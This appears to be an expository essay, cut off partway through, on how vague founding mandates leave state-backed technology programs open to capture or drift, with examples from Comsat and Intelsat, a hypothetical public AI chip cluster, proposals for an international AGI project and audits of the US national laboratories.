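# Vague public-interest mandates in state-backed technology programs and the risk of capture

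## What a vague mandate is, and how capture differs from drift

Governments have founded technology programs such as a company to run communications satellites, laboratories for nuclear research, a consortium in which rival chipmakers shared their research and, in recent years, clusters of AI chips for people who could not afford their own. A program's mandate is its founding text, which may be a statute, an executive order, a charter or the terms of an award. It sets out what the program is for, whom it should help, and what powers and duties come with the money.

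A vague mandate states a program's purpose in broad terms, such as serving "the public interest", national "competitiveness", or "sovereignty", without settling who should benefit, how to measure success, or which goal prevails when two conflict. Many founders of state-backed technology programs have written mandates like this.

The gaps matter when someone has to judge whether a program has stopped serving the public as the government promised. Critics often say that a private interest has "captured" the program, which is an easy charge to make. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a rulemaking captured when they had not got their way. The accusation alone is therefore weak evidence of capture. To make a stronger case, a critic has to know what the founders promised and the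 different ways a program can fall short of it.

### The five parts of a mandate

A mandate has five parts: a purpose, a set of beneficiaries, a measure of success, a rule for prioritizing conflicting goals, and a means of enforcement. A drafter can leave any of them unspecified.

Vagueness is easiest to spot in a mandate's purpose. "National competitiveness", for example, could mean higher exports, cheaper computing for every firm in the country, or one company that beats its foreign rivals.

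Most of the money depends on who counts as a beneficiary. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) explains why established firms care so much about this. Unless there is an acceptable way to limit who receives a subsidy, newcomers claim a share and dilute it. Airlines avoided this by moving quickly away from competitive bidding for air mail contracts, but Stigler observed that the leading universities never found a way to keep other claimants from federal research money. A firm already in a program therefore has good reason to want eligibility rules that fit it, and an open-ended clause lets it argue for them later.

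For the measure of success, Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, took an example from the US State Department, whose task included "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States". Nobody can put a reliable number on that. The Environmental Protection Agency illustrates the missing priority rule. Its instruction was to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and Tirole pointed out that even if officials could measure both the pollution and the cost, they would still need weights to trade one against the other. "Reasonable" does not supply them. (Economists have since built a formal model of what unclear missions do to an agency's effort.)

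Enforcement can be missing even when the other four parts are exact. A statute might reserve half of a machine's capacity for universities but give nobody the power to inspect the usage logs, withhold a payment or recover money already paid.

### Capture, drift, redirection and ordinary failure

Capture is a lasting shift in a program away from its stated public goal and toward an organized interest, caused by that interest's influence. Drift is a gradual move away from the stated goal caused by the organization's own incentives or by changed circumstances, not by an outside interest. Redirection occurs when new political leaders impose a different purpose, with or without a change in the law. Ordinary failure occurs when a program keeps its goal but does not reach it.

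Drift can begin with a staffing shortage. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, described "mission substitution", in which an agency takes on new tasks without new resources and moves staff off its core work to handle them. The risk grows when the new tasks are priorities for politicians who can help or hurt the careers of the agency's leaders. Drift of this kind resembles redirection, except that no one ordered the change.

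Redirection is often legitimate. Tirole observed that a company's owners broadly agree on what they want from it year after year, whereas an agency's goals come out of a political process and change with it. Agencies can also fail without a lobby's influence. The legal scholar Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, cited statutes that required agencies to determine regulated firms' costs and hold prices to them. The tools for doing so probably did not exist, so the agencies failed because legislators had asked for the impossible.

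All four can leave the same people better off, so the outcome alone doesn't reveal which one caused it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence also produce policies that favor some interests over others. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014) therefore set a high standard of proof. They say anyone who alleges capture should offer a model of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and demonstrate that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

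Four questions therefore make a workable test for technology programs. What was the stated goal? Who actually benefited? What mechanism links that beneficiary to the change? What would probably have happened otherwise?

The usual definition of capture presupposes some conception of the public interest, a difficulty that Engstrom (2013) raised. The test avoids having to define the public interest by starting from the founders' stated goal. But the vaguer that goal is, the less there is to compare the program with.

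The mechanism and the alternative are hard to establish. Coglianese notes that lobbying is observable, but its influence can be identified only by comparison with what would have happened without it. Whether an industry benefits also depends on the baseline. An industry that persuades a regulator to cut its costs from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion has benefited from lobbying, but it still pays billions. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may cause them to miss real cases of capture, but they think false alarms are currently more common. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce a policy's public benefit, but the policy remains beneficial overall. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no policy or a complete replacement.

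### Three classic arguments

The classic writers on capture studied regulators, but their reasoning also applies to programs that spend money. Posner counted subsidies of all sorts as economic regulation, and Stigler listed direct subsidies first among the things an industry may want from the state.

The political scientist Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, devoted a chapter to "The Life Cycle of Regulatory Commissions". In Posner's restatement of the theory, an agency starts with a genuine public purpose and the industry comes to dominate it over time. Bernstein's book quotes an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the older the new railroad commission grew, the more it would see things the railroads' way. Carpenter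 and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted this. Six years after his book, Bernstein wrote in *The Regulatory Process* that people believed the generalization about captured regulators partly because it had been repeated, and that scholars had rarely published in-depth studies.

Posner found the theory weak on other grounds. He asked why an industry strong enough to take over an agency created to tame it could not have prevented the agency's creation. The railroad commission's history also seems to contradict the theory, since later amendments to its statute were less favorable to the railroads than the original act. Nor does an aging agency have to end up captured. In the political model of Weingast (1978), producers dominate an agency once the wider public stops rewarding politicians for attention to the issue, and the agency can recover when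 the public starts again. Posner also described a life cycle that involves drift, as defined above, without capture. Legislators watch an agency closely while its problem is new, then turn to other business. An old program that has strayed from its goal may therefore have been captured or may have drifted.

In *The End of Liberalism* (1969, reissued in 2009), Theodore Lowi traced capture to delegation. He argued that American government grew by taking on the programs that organized interests wanted and assigning them to agencies, which then became captives of those interests. "The Public Philosophy" (Lowi 1967) had already named this doctrine "interest-group liberalism". Of the classic arguments, this one bears most directly on vague mandates, because when a statute contains no standard, administrators work out the terms with whichever groups they deal with every day. Lowi's remedy, "juridical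 democracy", would have limited federal action to fields in which legislators could enact a clear rule. Legal scholars objected that courts had no workable test for how much delegation is too much.

Stigler dropped the assumption that agencies start out serving the public. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". His explanation rests on the effort it takes a voter to stay informed. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Learning about the quotas and campaigning against them would have cost any one consumer more than that, while a refiner gained enough from them to justify a serious political effort. Economists call this pattern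 concentrated benefits and dispersed costs, and ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's use of it to Mancur Olson's work on why compact groups organize more easily than large ones. James Q. Wilson later classified policies by whether their costs and benefits were concentrated or dispersed, and Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) examines that scheme. A technology subsidy usually goes to a few large recipients and is funded by a great many taxpayers.

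Stigler's evidence is uneven. The strongest is on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railroad station, but only half that if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where the average rail haul was longer and trucks threatened the railroads less. In his study of occupational licensing, over half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". An anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists his famous sentence as its first example of overclaiming.

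The smallest refiners received oil quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%, because political decisions give small firms more weight than a market would. An industry may therefore have captured a program even if the program spreads its money over many small companies.

### The case for vague wording

Legislators have good reasons to write vague mandates. Lawmaking requires bargaining, and Posner argued that bargaining gets rapidly harder as more people take part, so a busy legislature increasingly delegates decisions to agencies. A bill that named every winner might never pass. Bernstein expected legislators to state their goals least clearly on the most controversial issues, and thought many questions were too complex to settle before specific cases arose. He also thought that broad policies were poor guides to decisions, but that narrow ones fitted few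 cases.

Tirole warns against fuzzy missions but concedes that a narrow mission can fail in circumstances nobody foresaw. He gives the example of a central bank facing a banking crisis while politicians are deadlocked. The problem is greater for technology, which changes so quickly that a statute specifying particular chips could be out of date before the machine was running.

*In Search of the Public Interest* (Short, 2023) offers the most direct defense of vague mandates. It examined what agencies do when a statute requires them to regulate in the public interest. Short concluded that such standards do not create the constitutional problems of excessive delegation that critics fear. That answers much of the legal complaint, but a lawful decision can still favor the best-organized applicant for funding.

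A lobby may also seek vague wording when a law is being drafted. The railroads supported the first Interstate Commerce Act, AT&T pressed for state regulation of telephones, and truckers and airlines backed the extension of regulation to their own industries. The railroad commission's mandate came to include "balance" among competing modes of transport, a goal that Posner could not explain on public-interest grounds. An interest that cannot win an open preference may settle for a word like that and argue over its meaning later, before officials who hear from few others. Posner adds that other groups supported these laws too, so an industry's backing is not decisive. Still, where a lobby shaped the text, a program can follow its mandate exactly and serve that lobby from the start, so any account of how capture happened has to include the drafting.

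### An invented example: 1,000 chips

Suppose a government buys 1,000 AI chips and opens them as a public cluster "for the public interest and national competitiveness". The law contains no further instruction. Running nonstop, the chips supply 8.76 million chip-hours a year (1,000 chips times 8,760 hours). An office has to divide those hours and might do so in any of these ways.

| Split | Universities and public bodies | Start-ups | Large companies | With a 40% floor for universities and public bodies |
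|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 80% | 15% | 5% | Complies |
| Start-up | 35% | 55% | 10% | Breach, 438,000 hours short |
| Champion | 5% | 10% | 85% | Breach, 3,066,000 hours short |

All three splits satisfy the original text. The office could defend the Campus split as support for open science and training, the Start-up split as support for competition, and the Champion split as the only way to give domestic companies enough computing to match foreign rivals. An auditor with complete usage logs would have no violation to report.

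Now the legislature adds a sentence requiring that at least 40% of each year's chip-hours, or 3.504 million hours, go to universities and public bodies. The Campus split provides twice that amount. The Start-up split falls short by the equivalent of 50 chips running all year, and the Champion split by 350.

The floor specifies a beneficiary and gives the auditor something to count, but it leaves the other 60% as open as before and carries no penalty. It also raises new questions, such as whether an hour counts when the office offers it or when somebody runs a job, and whether a university laboratory under contract to a large company counts as a university.

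Suppose an audit then finds the Champion split. That would establish a breach but not its cause. It would be capture if the large companies had placed their own people on the allocation committee and gotten the scoring rules rewritten. They had a motive, since at an assumed $2 an hour, the missing hours are worth about $6 million a year to a handful of firms but only six cents to each of 100 million taxpayers. It would be drift if the office's managers had earned praise for keeping the machine busy and large companies were the easiest customers to fill it with. Other possible causes are that a new minister ordered the office to put exporters first, or that the office built an application system so bad that few academics got through it.

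Universities, like companies, are an organized interest. If their association drafted the floor, someone who thought competitiveness was the program's main goal could make the same charge against the Campus split. In either case, the committee's minutes and the applications from before the lobbying began would help test the charge. If universities had been asking for only 5% of the hours all along, the companies' seats on the committee probably changed very little.

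## Comsat and the promise of satellites for the public, 1962 to 2000

In 1962 the US Congress chartered the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build and run the American part of a worldwide satellite network. Investors owned it and expected dividends, although taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the research. In the founding statute, Congress promised benefits to callers, telegraph companies, equipment makers and poor countries. Opponents predicted that AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, would get most of the benefit.

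### Three ways to own a satellite system

In the summer of 1960, AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, that it planned a global satellite system. It already handled almost all international calls from the United States, and it later paid for its own experimental satellite, Telstar. AT&T favored satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need costly ground stations to track them. According to Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), officials expected an AT&T network to link rich countries and neglect the poorer ones that Washington hoped to win over from Moscow. The State Department wanted public ownership for diplomatic reasons, and the Justice Department wanted it because of concerns about monopoly. The Defense Department preferred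 a private owner because it feared that legislation would take too long.

The FCC sided with the carriers, the companies that transmit messages for the public. Asher Ende, a senior FCC official, wrote in *International Telecommunications* (1969) that the commission asked a committee of interested carriers for advice and relied heavily on their report when it recommended private ownership to Congress. Critics complained that the commission had consulted the companies with the most to gain from keeping the government out. Ende explained the choice differently in Seavey's *Interview with Asher Ende* (1985), part of an oral history of Comsat. He said that FCC staff saw a satellite as a relay tower without the tower, and that only AT&T had the money and laboratories to launch one. He added that the same commission had forced AT&T to cut its evening rates.

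In Congress, Senator Estes Kefauver's group wanted the government to own and operate the system, while Senator Robert Kerr's group favored ownership and operation by the carriers. The economist Levin (1965) set out the case for each side in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*. Supporters of a government system argued that it would have no cables to protect and could bear early losses, much as governments build highways for private trucking firms. Opponents feared that the government would use satellites as a foothold in the rest of the industry. They also thought private companies would hire engineers faster and should bear the early losses, which forecasters expected to last until 1970 or 1975.

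The choice of owner mattered more because a second system was unlikely for years. One satellite over the Atlantic could carry as much traffic as all the world's overseas voice channels carried in 1962. Nobody formally proposed in Congress that AT&T own the system alone. The compromise was a new corporation that the carriers and the public would own equally.

Kefauver's allies tried to stop the bill with a filibuster, in which senators hold the floor to prevent a vote. Bernard Fensterwald, staff director of Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee, described the effort in Seavey's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985). Some 22 senators took part, most of them liberal Democrats who had condemned filibusters for years, and Russell Long of Louisiana taught them the procedure. They argued that the public had spent about $2 billion on the research and should keep what it had bought. If the government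 would not run the system, they wanted it to offer the research to every company. They saw no need for a monopoly in the satellite business, and they thought a joint venture among rivals would weaken competition.

The Senate eventually voted to end the debate. Fensterwald insisted that the vote had nothing to do with the bill's merits, and that a few senators gave way so that routine measures could pass before a June 30 deadline. His explanation is uncertain, because he was speaking 23 years later and the bill did not become law until August 31. He thought the half share for the public was better than simply handing the system to AT&T, but he also called the concessions "cosmetic".

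### What section 102 promised

Section 102 of the U.S. *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* declared that the new satellite system was to be "responsive to public needs and national objectives" and contribute to world peace. It then listed five more specific goals, and other sections gave officials duties related to each.

| Goal | Wording in section 102 | Related duty elsewhere in the Act |
|---|---|---|
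| Global coverage | "at the earliest practicable date" | The President had to foster a national program "as expeditiously as possible" |
| Service to poorer countries | "care and attention" to "economically less developed countries and areas" | The FCC had to begin proceedings to require a link if the Secretary of State advised that it served the national interest |
| Lower charges | Benefits reflected in "quality of services and charges" | The FCC had to see that savings from satellites reached public rates |
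| Competition | "maximum competition" in supplying the system, and stronger competition in services to the public | The FCC had to ensure effective competition in purchasing |
| Access | "nondiscriminatory access" for "all authorized users" | The FCC had to secure equitable access for "authorized carriers" |

The section does not rank these goals. Levin saw that they would conflict. Links to remote countries could raise the average cost of the system and therefore everyone's charges, and building quickly meant relying on the established companies, which made competition less likely. Ende, whose job was to carry out the Act, made the same complaint more bluntly to Seavey. Congress had told the FCC to serve rich and poor countries equally, which meant averaging costs, and also to pass on every saving. It had asked for more competition while creating a company that would face no competition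 for years. He called the result "a monstrosity" and blamed the legislation for about 70% of the problems that followed.

Congress also set no date for global coverage, no target for rates and no minimum number of poor countries to connect. An official could satisfy the clause on poorer countries just by paying attention to them. Section 102 promised fair access to "users", but the FCC's enforceable duty covered only "carriers". Section 305 let Comsat sell to carriers and to "other authorized entities", without defining those entities.

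The Act subjected Comsat to the antitrust laws, without the open exemption that Kefauver's allies had feared. But Levin pointed out that the company could defend a restraint on trade by citing one of its statutory goals, a defense that an ordinary joint venture would lack. A longer list of goals therefore gave Comsat more possible defenses.

### Who controlled the company

Comsat had 15 directors. The President appointed three with the Senate's consent, the carriers that held stock elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No carrier could vote for more than three directors. The carriers together could own no more than half the voting stock, and no other shareholder could own more than 10%.

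The FCC had power over almost everything else. It approved the satellites' technical design, licensed ground stations, regulated rates, supervised purchasing and had to authorize any later issue of stock. Congress also reserved the right to amend or repeal the Act. Of the five parts of a mandate, the Act was weak on priorities and measures of success but unusually strong on means of enforcement.

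The first directors tried to spread ownership widely. The Act allowed them to charge up to $100 a share, but they set the price at $20 and limited each noncarrier to 1% of the stock. The 1964 offering raised $200 million. AT&T still received 29%, worth about $58 million, after the board applied an FCC formula that reduced its allocation. The next largest shareholder among the carriers, International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), had 10.5%.

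The other major carriers sold their shares within a few years. In 1969 Congress replaced the carriers' six fixed board seats with a sliding scale. Carriers holding between 25% and 35% of the stock elected three directors, and carriers holding less than 8% elected none. AT&T still had its 29% stake and three seats in June 1972, and it sold its shares in 1973.

Levin doubted that AT&T's power over Comsat came mainly from its board seats and shares. AT&T and the government would be Comsat's largest customers, and AT&T also owned the competing cables. It could send its calls through those cables, leaving satellite capacity unused and the cost per satellite call high, and a limit on stock ownership would not prevent this. The Act even made cables a better investment for carriers than Comsat's voting stock. Regulators let carriers earn a return on their "rate base", the value of the property they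 used to serve the public, and section 304 excluded that stock from it.

### Comsat becomes a wholesaler

The first big dispute was over the undefined term "authorized entities". Comsat wanted to lease circuits directly to large customers, such as companies that needed a permanent line to London. The carriers wanted it to lease only to them. Ende told Seavey that the legislative history supported any answer, because "Everybody said everything."

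In 1966 the FCC ruled that Comsat could lawfully serve customers other than carriers, but that as a matter of policy the commission would rarely permit it. There were two main exceptions: Comsat could serve a customer directly if the carriers refused to provide a satellite circuit, and it could serve government agencies if the President's telecommunications adviser thought this was in the national interest. Otherwise Comsat became a "carrier's carrier", a wholesaler to companies that owned half its stock and competed with it.

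The carriers gained most from the ruling, but Ende defended it as a protection for ordinary customers. Comsat wanted to offer only leased circuits, not telephone calls or telegrams. Leased circuits were among the fastest-growing services, and the telegraph companies depended on them. Ende argued that if those companies lost this income, people who sent messages would pay much more. Nobody tested this prediction, and Ende was defending his own agency's decision. But the FCC had acted on the same reasoning two years earlier, when it barred AT&T from new leased services combining voice and data to preserve that market for the telegraph companies. The 1966 ruling is at least as consistent with a settled policy of keeping the weaker carriers in business as it is with a favor to AT&T.

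The ruling also required the carriers to pass on their savings from satellites, and charges for leased circuits did fall. Between 1965 and 1969 the monthly charge for the American end of a voice circuit dropped from $8,500 to $6,000 between New York and London, and from $15,000 to $10,000 between San Francisco and Tokyo. The text of the Act would have allowed either this ruling or the opposite one.

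The carriers also gained a share of the ground stations. Congress had told the FCC to license Comsat or the carriers "without preference to either", which gave the commission no reason to choose one arrangement over another. The FCC first gave Comsat all three initial stations. In 1966, faced with competing applications for more, it gave Comsat half of each station and the management of all of them, and divided the other half among the carriers. AT&T's share of the stations on the US mainland was 28.5%.

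### Cables and rates

AT&T kept laying cables while Comsat launched satellites, and the FCC had to decide how much of each the public needed. In 1966 it approved both a ground station in Puerto Rico and a high-capacity cable to the Virgin Islands. Comsat feared that the carriers would fill their own cable first. The FCC therefore ruled that, once the station opened, no carrier could use the cable for that area until it had leased as many satellite circuits as it was using in the cable. The carriers then had to divide new circuits equally between cable and satellite.

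Two years later Comsat opposed a fifth transatlantic telephone cable, arguing that it would take traffic from satellites already on order and raise the cost of every satellite circuit. The FCC approved the cable on the condition that its owners fill it at the same pace as the satellites. The commission also required telephone rates to fall by at least 25% and leased-circuit rates by more than 25%.

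The agreement gave AT&T its cable and Comsat a guaranteed share of the traffic. It also benefited the public, since having both systems protected against breakdowns. When a satellite over the Atlantic failed in June 1969, carriers moved Caribbean traffic to the new cable and freed satellite capacity for other routes. The Act allowed this arrangement because it regulated additions to the satellite system but gave satellites no priority over cables.

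The quotas are also evidence against the simplest account of capture, in which the FCC worked for AT&T, because such a regulator would have had no reason to make AT&T use a competitor's satellites. Ende recalled that without pressure from the FCC, the carriers would have used satellites only for places their cables did not reach, such as Chile.

The FCC was less active on rates, even though Congress had specifically instructed it to make sure customers received the savings from satellites. As of the fall of 1969, it had not held a formal hearing on international rates since 1958 and had never held one on international telephone rates. It negotiated reductions instead, usually when a company needed approval for a new cable. Callers paid less as a result, but nobody had established how much satellites had saved or whether customers were receiving all of the savings. Cables were also getting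 cheaper. AT&T expected the fourth generation to cost only 5% as much per voice channel as the first, so some of the reductions would probably have come without Comsat.

### Opening the domestic market

The Act did not give Comsat a monopoly on satellites within the United States. ABC applied to link its television stations by satellite in 1965, and the FCC took nearly seven years to settle on a policy. Eight groups had proposed systems by the time the FCC's order, *Establishment of Domestic Communications-Satellite Facilities by Non-Governmental Entities* (1972), opened the field to any qualified applicant.

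The order restricted the two strongest applicants. AT&T could use satellites for ordinary telephone service, a military telephone network and emergencies, but for up to three years it could not use them for specialized services such as leased lines on the US mainland. The FCC also rejected a plan for Comsat to build satellites under contract for AT&T. Comsat could either act as a wholesaler to all carriers, including AT&T, on the same terms, or sell directly to the public without AT&T as a customer. The commission confirmed Levin's worry about customers when it reasoned that AT&T would be a principal source of Comsat's domestic revenue, so it was "not realistic" to expect Comsat to compete hard against it.

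New entrants and the businesses they hoped to serve gained the most. Callers in Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico were also supposed to benefit, because the FCC required carriers serving them by satellite to propose bringing rates there into line with those on the mainland. In 1966 the Ford Foundation had proposed spending the networks' savings from satellites on public television, as a "people's dividend" on the $40 billion the country had invested in space. The FCC did not set aside such a fund or require free service for public broadcasters.

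Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who voted for the order reluctantly, wrote that the commission had been a "captive". He meant that it reacted to whichever forces were pushing it, rather than to AT&T alone, and had far fewer resources for analysis than the companies and the White House. According to his chronology, the FCC was ready in early 1969 to approve a pilot system directed by Comsat, as a task force under President Johnson had recommended. The new administration asked it to wait, then recommended open entry in January 1970, and the FCC moved toward that policy. The existing law permitted either approach, so the FCC could change direction without new legislation.

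### Other businesses and the sale

As competition grew, Comsat looked for income elsewhere. In 1980 it formed a subsidiary to broadcast television from satellites directly to homes, according to *Communications Satellite Corporation*, an encyclopedia entry from the Museum of Broadcast Communications. The entry concludes that the company "historically favored the business end of its mandate." In the 1990s Comsat also controlled two sports teams, the Denver Nuggets in basketball and the Colorado Avalanche in hockey.

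Any gains from such ventures went to shareholders. The Act gave Comsat the usual corporate powers, but only for the purposes Congress had listed. Satellite television could plausibly fit those purposes, but a basketball team is much harder to connect to them. No carrier stood to benefit from Comsat owning a team, so this looks like drift from those purposes, caused by the company's search for profit as its original business became less secure.

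The original law prevented any single company from buying Comsat outright, but it also allowed Congress to change its terms. Congress removed the ownership limits in 2000. The defense company Lockheed Martin completed its purchase of Comsat that year, and the proceeds went to shareholders.

### Capture and the evidence of success

Fensterwald believed that AT&T had dominated Comsat, as Kefauver's side had predicted. He based this on AT&T's size and gave Seavey no example of a decision AT&T had forced. He also thought that Comsat had been well run and that the carriers had never controlled the FCC.

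The choice of satellite is a better test. Levin had worried that AT&T would steer Comsat toward the medium-orbit satellites it had worked on, or slow the technology down to protect its cables. In March 1964 Comsat instead ordered a satellite from Hughes Aircraft, a manufacturer outside the carriers' group, for an orbit where it would appear to hover over one spot. That design needed simpler ground stations, so it suited poorer countries better.

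The network also arrived quickly. In August 1964 the United States and its allies created Intelsat, an international organization that would own the satellites, with Comsat as its manager. Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965. By the televised moon landing in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy committed the country to the idea, the network reached every continent. AT&T could probably have built a system sooner, but it would have been less likely to cover the world.

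There is a reasonable case that capture shaped the outcome on ground stations and the 1966 ruling. The carriers lobbied for both and benefited from them, and the Act's undefined terms gave them room to argue. It is harder to say what would have happened without their lobbying, because the FCC already believed in protecting the weaker carriers. If this was capture, it was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the public still got a working system and lower rates.

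Within a month of the Act's passage, American officials had decided to leave poorer countries out of the negotiations over Intelsat. They expected these countries to demand one vote per country, while the United States wanted votes in proportion to use. Many poorer countries later joined and benefited from Intelsat's rules against price discrimination. When competition forced prices down on busy routes between rich countries, Intelsat had to lower them elsewhere too. Forethought names this among the reasons rich members stopped supporting the organization. After the Cold War, the United States also had less interest in using satellites to win friends, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

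### Intelsat as a model for AI

Hadshar and MacAskill propose early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They think the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, fit less well because AGI's main uses will probably be commercial. They cite Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. They do not argue that an international AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the others.

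Their account covers control more than purpose. The United States began with about 61% of Intelsat's votes, according to Levin. (Hadshar and MacAskill give 60.1%, but new members could dilute the founders' shares by up to 17%, and the United States would then have kept the majority they describe only if it had started with about 61%.) Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them if those three supported the Americans.

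The allies accepted this because the agreement was temporary. The United States had promised to negotiate a permanent one, and everyone expected its technological lead to have shrunk by then. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat in a transition that lasted until 1979. The fixed commitment to renegotiate therefore shifted control, which the broad language in section 102 had not done.

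Hadshar and MacAskill judge that Intelsat achieved its objectives, by which they mainly mean the American government's foreign policy aims, such as beating the Soviet Union to a global system and gaining influence in developing countries. They give little weight to lower charges and competition among American companies, and a reader who put those goals first could judge the same history less favorably. They also acknowledge that AGI would have greater military importance than satellites did, and that governments have been less involved in developing it.

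Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which describes itself as closer to work in progress, drafts a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The project would aim to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive uses. The treaty defines "beneficial" partly as "broadly beneficial to society", so the project's purpose would be about as open to interpretation as Comsat's.

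The provisions on control are much more specific. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founding countries 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, which would get no vote. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The proposal's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

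The omission could let the United States make every major decision alone. If the treaty counted only shares that carried votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points already allotted, or 67.5%, before the project sold any of the remaining 23%. Its share of the vote would be the same if companies bought the entire 23%.

Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would replace it within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. In 1964 the allies could wait because they expected to be stronger at the next negotiation. Hadshar and MacAskill concede that American dominance in AI might instead grow, and in that case the United States would have less reason to give up control later.

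## The unclear missions of the US national laboratories, 1946 to 1998

Congress never wrote a founding statute for the US national laboratories equivalent to Comsat's, which had more goals than one company could easily reconcile. An expert whom federal auditors consulted in the early 1990s complained that no legislation defined the laboratories' missions, although they were spending about $6 billion a year.

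Most of the laboratories began during or just after the Second World War as part of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By 1994 the Department of Energy (DOE) owned nine large ones, which together employed more than 50,000 people. Each worked for several DOE programs at once. The General Accounting Office (GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004), which audits federal programs for Congress, spent much of the 1990s trying to establish what the laboratories were for. Its fullest account is *Department of Energy* (1995).

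### Government owners and private operators

The government owned the land and buildings and paid for the work, but a university or company ran each laboratory and employed its scientists. This "government-owned, contractor-operated" model made the laboratories more attractive to researchers. The contracts usually ran for five years, but some contractors stayed for decades. The University of Chicago ran Argonne, near Chicago, from 1946, and the University of California ran three laboratories, including the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore.

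The contractors took little financial risk. DOE reimbursed nearly all their costs unless top managers had acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct. Victor Rezendes, who directed GAO's work on energy and science, testified to Congress that the contractors' fees ranged from 0.3% to 3% of a contract's total cost (*Adopting New Missions and Managing Effectively Pose Significant Challenges*, 1994). Nonprofit contractors, which ran most of the laboratories, received a fixed fee, so DOE could not pay them less for poor work.

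Separate DOE offices for weapons, physics, fossil fuels and other fields each chose and funded their own projects at the laboratories. One laboratory manager told GAO that the officials in these offices did not care about a laboratory's mission and sent work wherever they found talent.

The lines of authority were even harder to follow. The office that gave a laboratory the most money usually acted as its "landlord", responsible for the whole site. But the contract was managed by a regional DOE office that reported to a different part of headquarters. Los Alamos, for example, got most of its money from the weapons office but answered to a field manager outside it. Each project had a sponsor who knew its purpose, but nobody was responsible for defining the purpose of the laboratory as a whole.

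### From bombs to competitiveness

The wartime laboratories had a clear purpose, and their knowledge of reactors led naturally to work on nuclear power. In 1967 Congress recognized their role in environmental and public health research, and in 1971 it let them work on non-nuclear energy. They became part of the Department of Energy when Congress created it in 1977. During the 1980s several laws encouraged them to transfer technology to American companies.

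The collapse of the Soviet Union then weakened the laboratories' original purpose, and officials began to ask whether the country needed three weapons laboratories. By 1994 Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were spending less than half their budgets on nuclear weapons. GAO said they had diversified "in order to maintain their preeminent talent and facilities". That goal gave the laboratories a reason to seek new work but did not identify which work the public needed.

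Congress considered more specific instructions. A bill the Senate passed in 1993 would have required the laboratories to spend 20% of their budgets on partnerships with industry and universities. A House bill from the same year listed missions and suggested ways to measure progress toward them.

### The 1995 audit

GAO's staff worked on the audit from July 1992 to December 1994. They asked each of the nine laboratories to name the five programs that best represented its work and its future, then chose three from each list to examine. They interviewed the managers of those programs, laboratory directors, contractors' representatives and DOE officials in Washington and the field. They also held one focus group for laboratory managers and another for managers at DOE headquarters. Seven outside experts, including a former director of Los Alamos, formed a panel under Lewis Branscomb of Harvard,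 a former chief scientist of IBM.

The auditors concluded that the laboratories had no clearly defined missions, individually or as a group. Their mission statements mostly listed fields of work, such as defense, energy, environmental cleanup and basic science. One manager called the statements "generic" and said they looked remarkably similar. Others told GAO, "we don't really have a mission". The statements also came without a strategy for bringing the laboratories together to meet national goals.

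GAO put much of the blame on program-by-program management. Research on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, needed people who understood what the weapons could do, but that research and weapons research took place in different laboratories under different assistant secretaries. Laboratories could cooperate, however, and managers credited rapid progress in one program on global environmental change to its use of nine laboratories.

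Another cause was that Congress, DOE and the laboratories had not agreed about the future. Advisory groups had asked DOE to clarify the missions in 1983, 1992 and 1993. In 1982 another group had recommended appointing a senior official solely to oversee the laboratories, but DOE had not done so. It created an Office of Laboratory Management in 1993 but gave it no authority to settle disputes between program offices.

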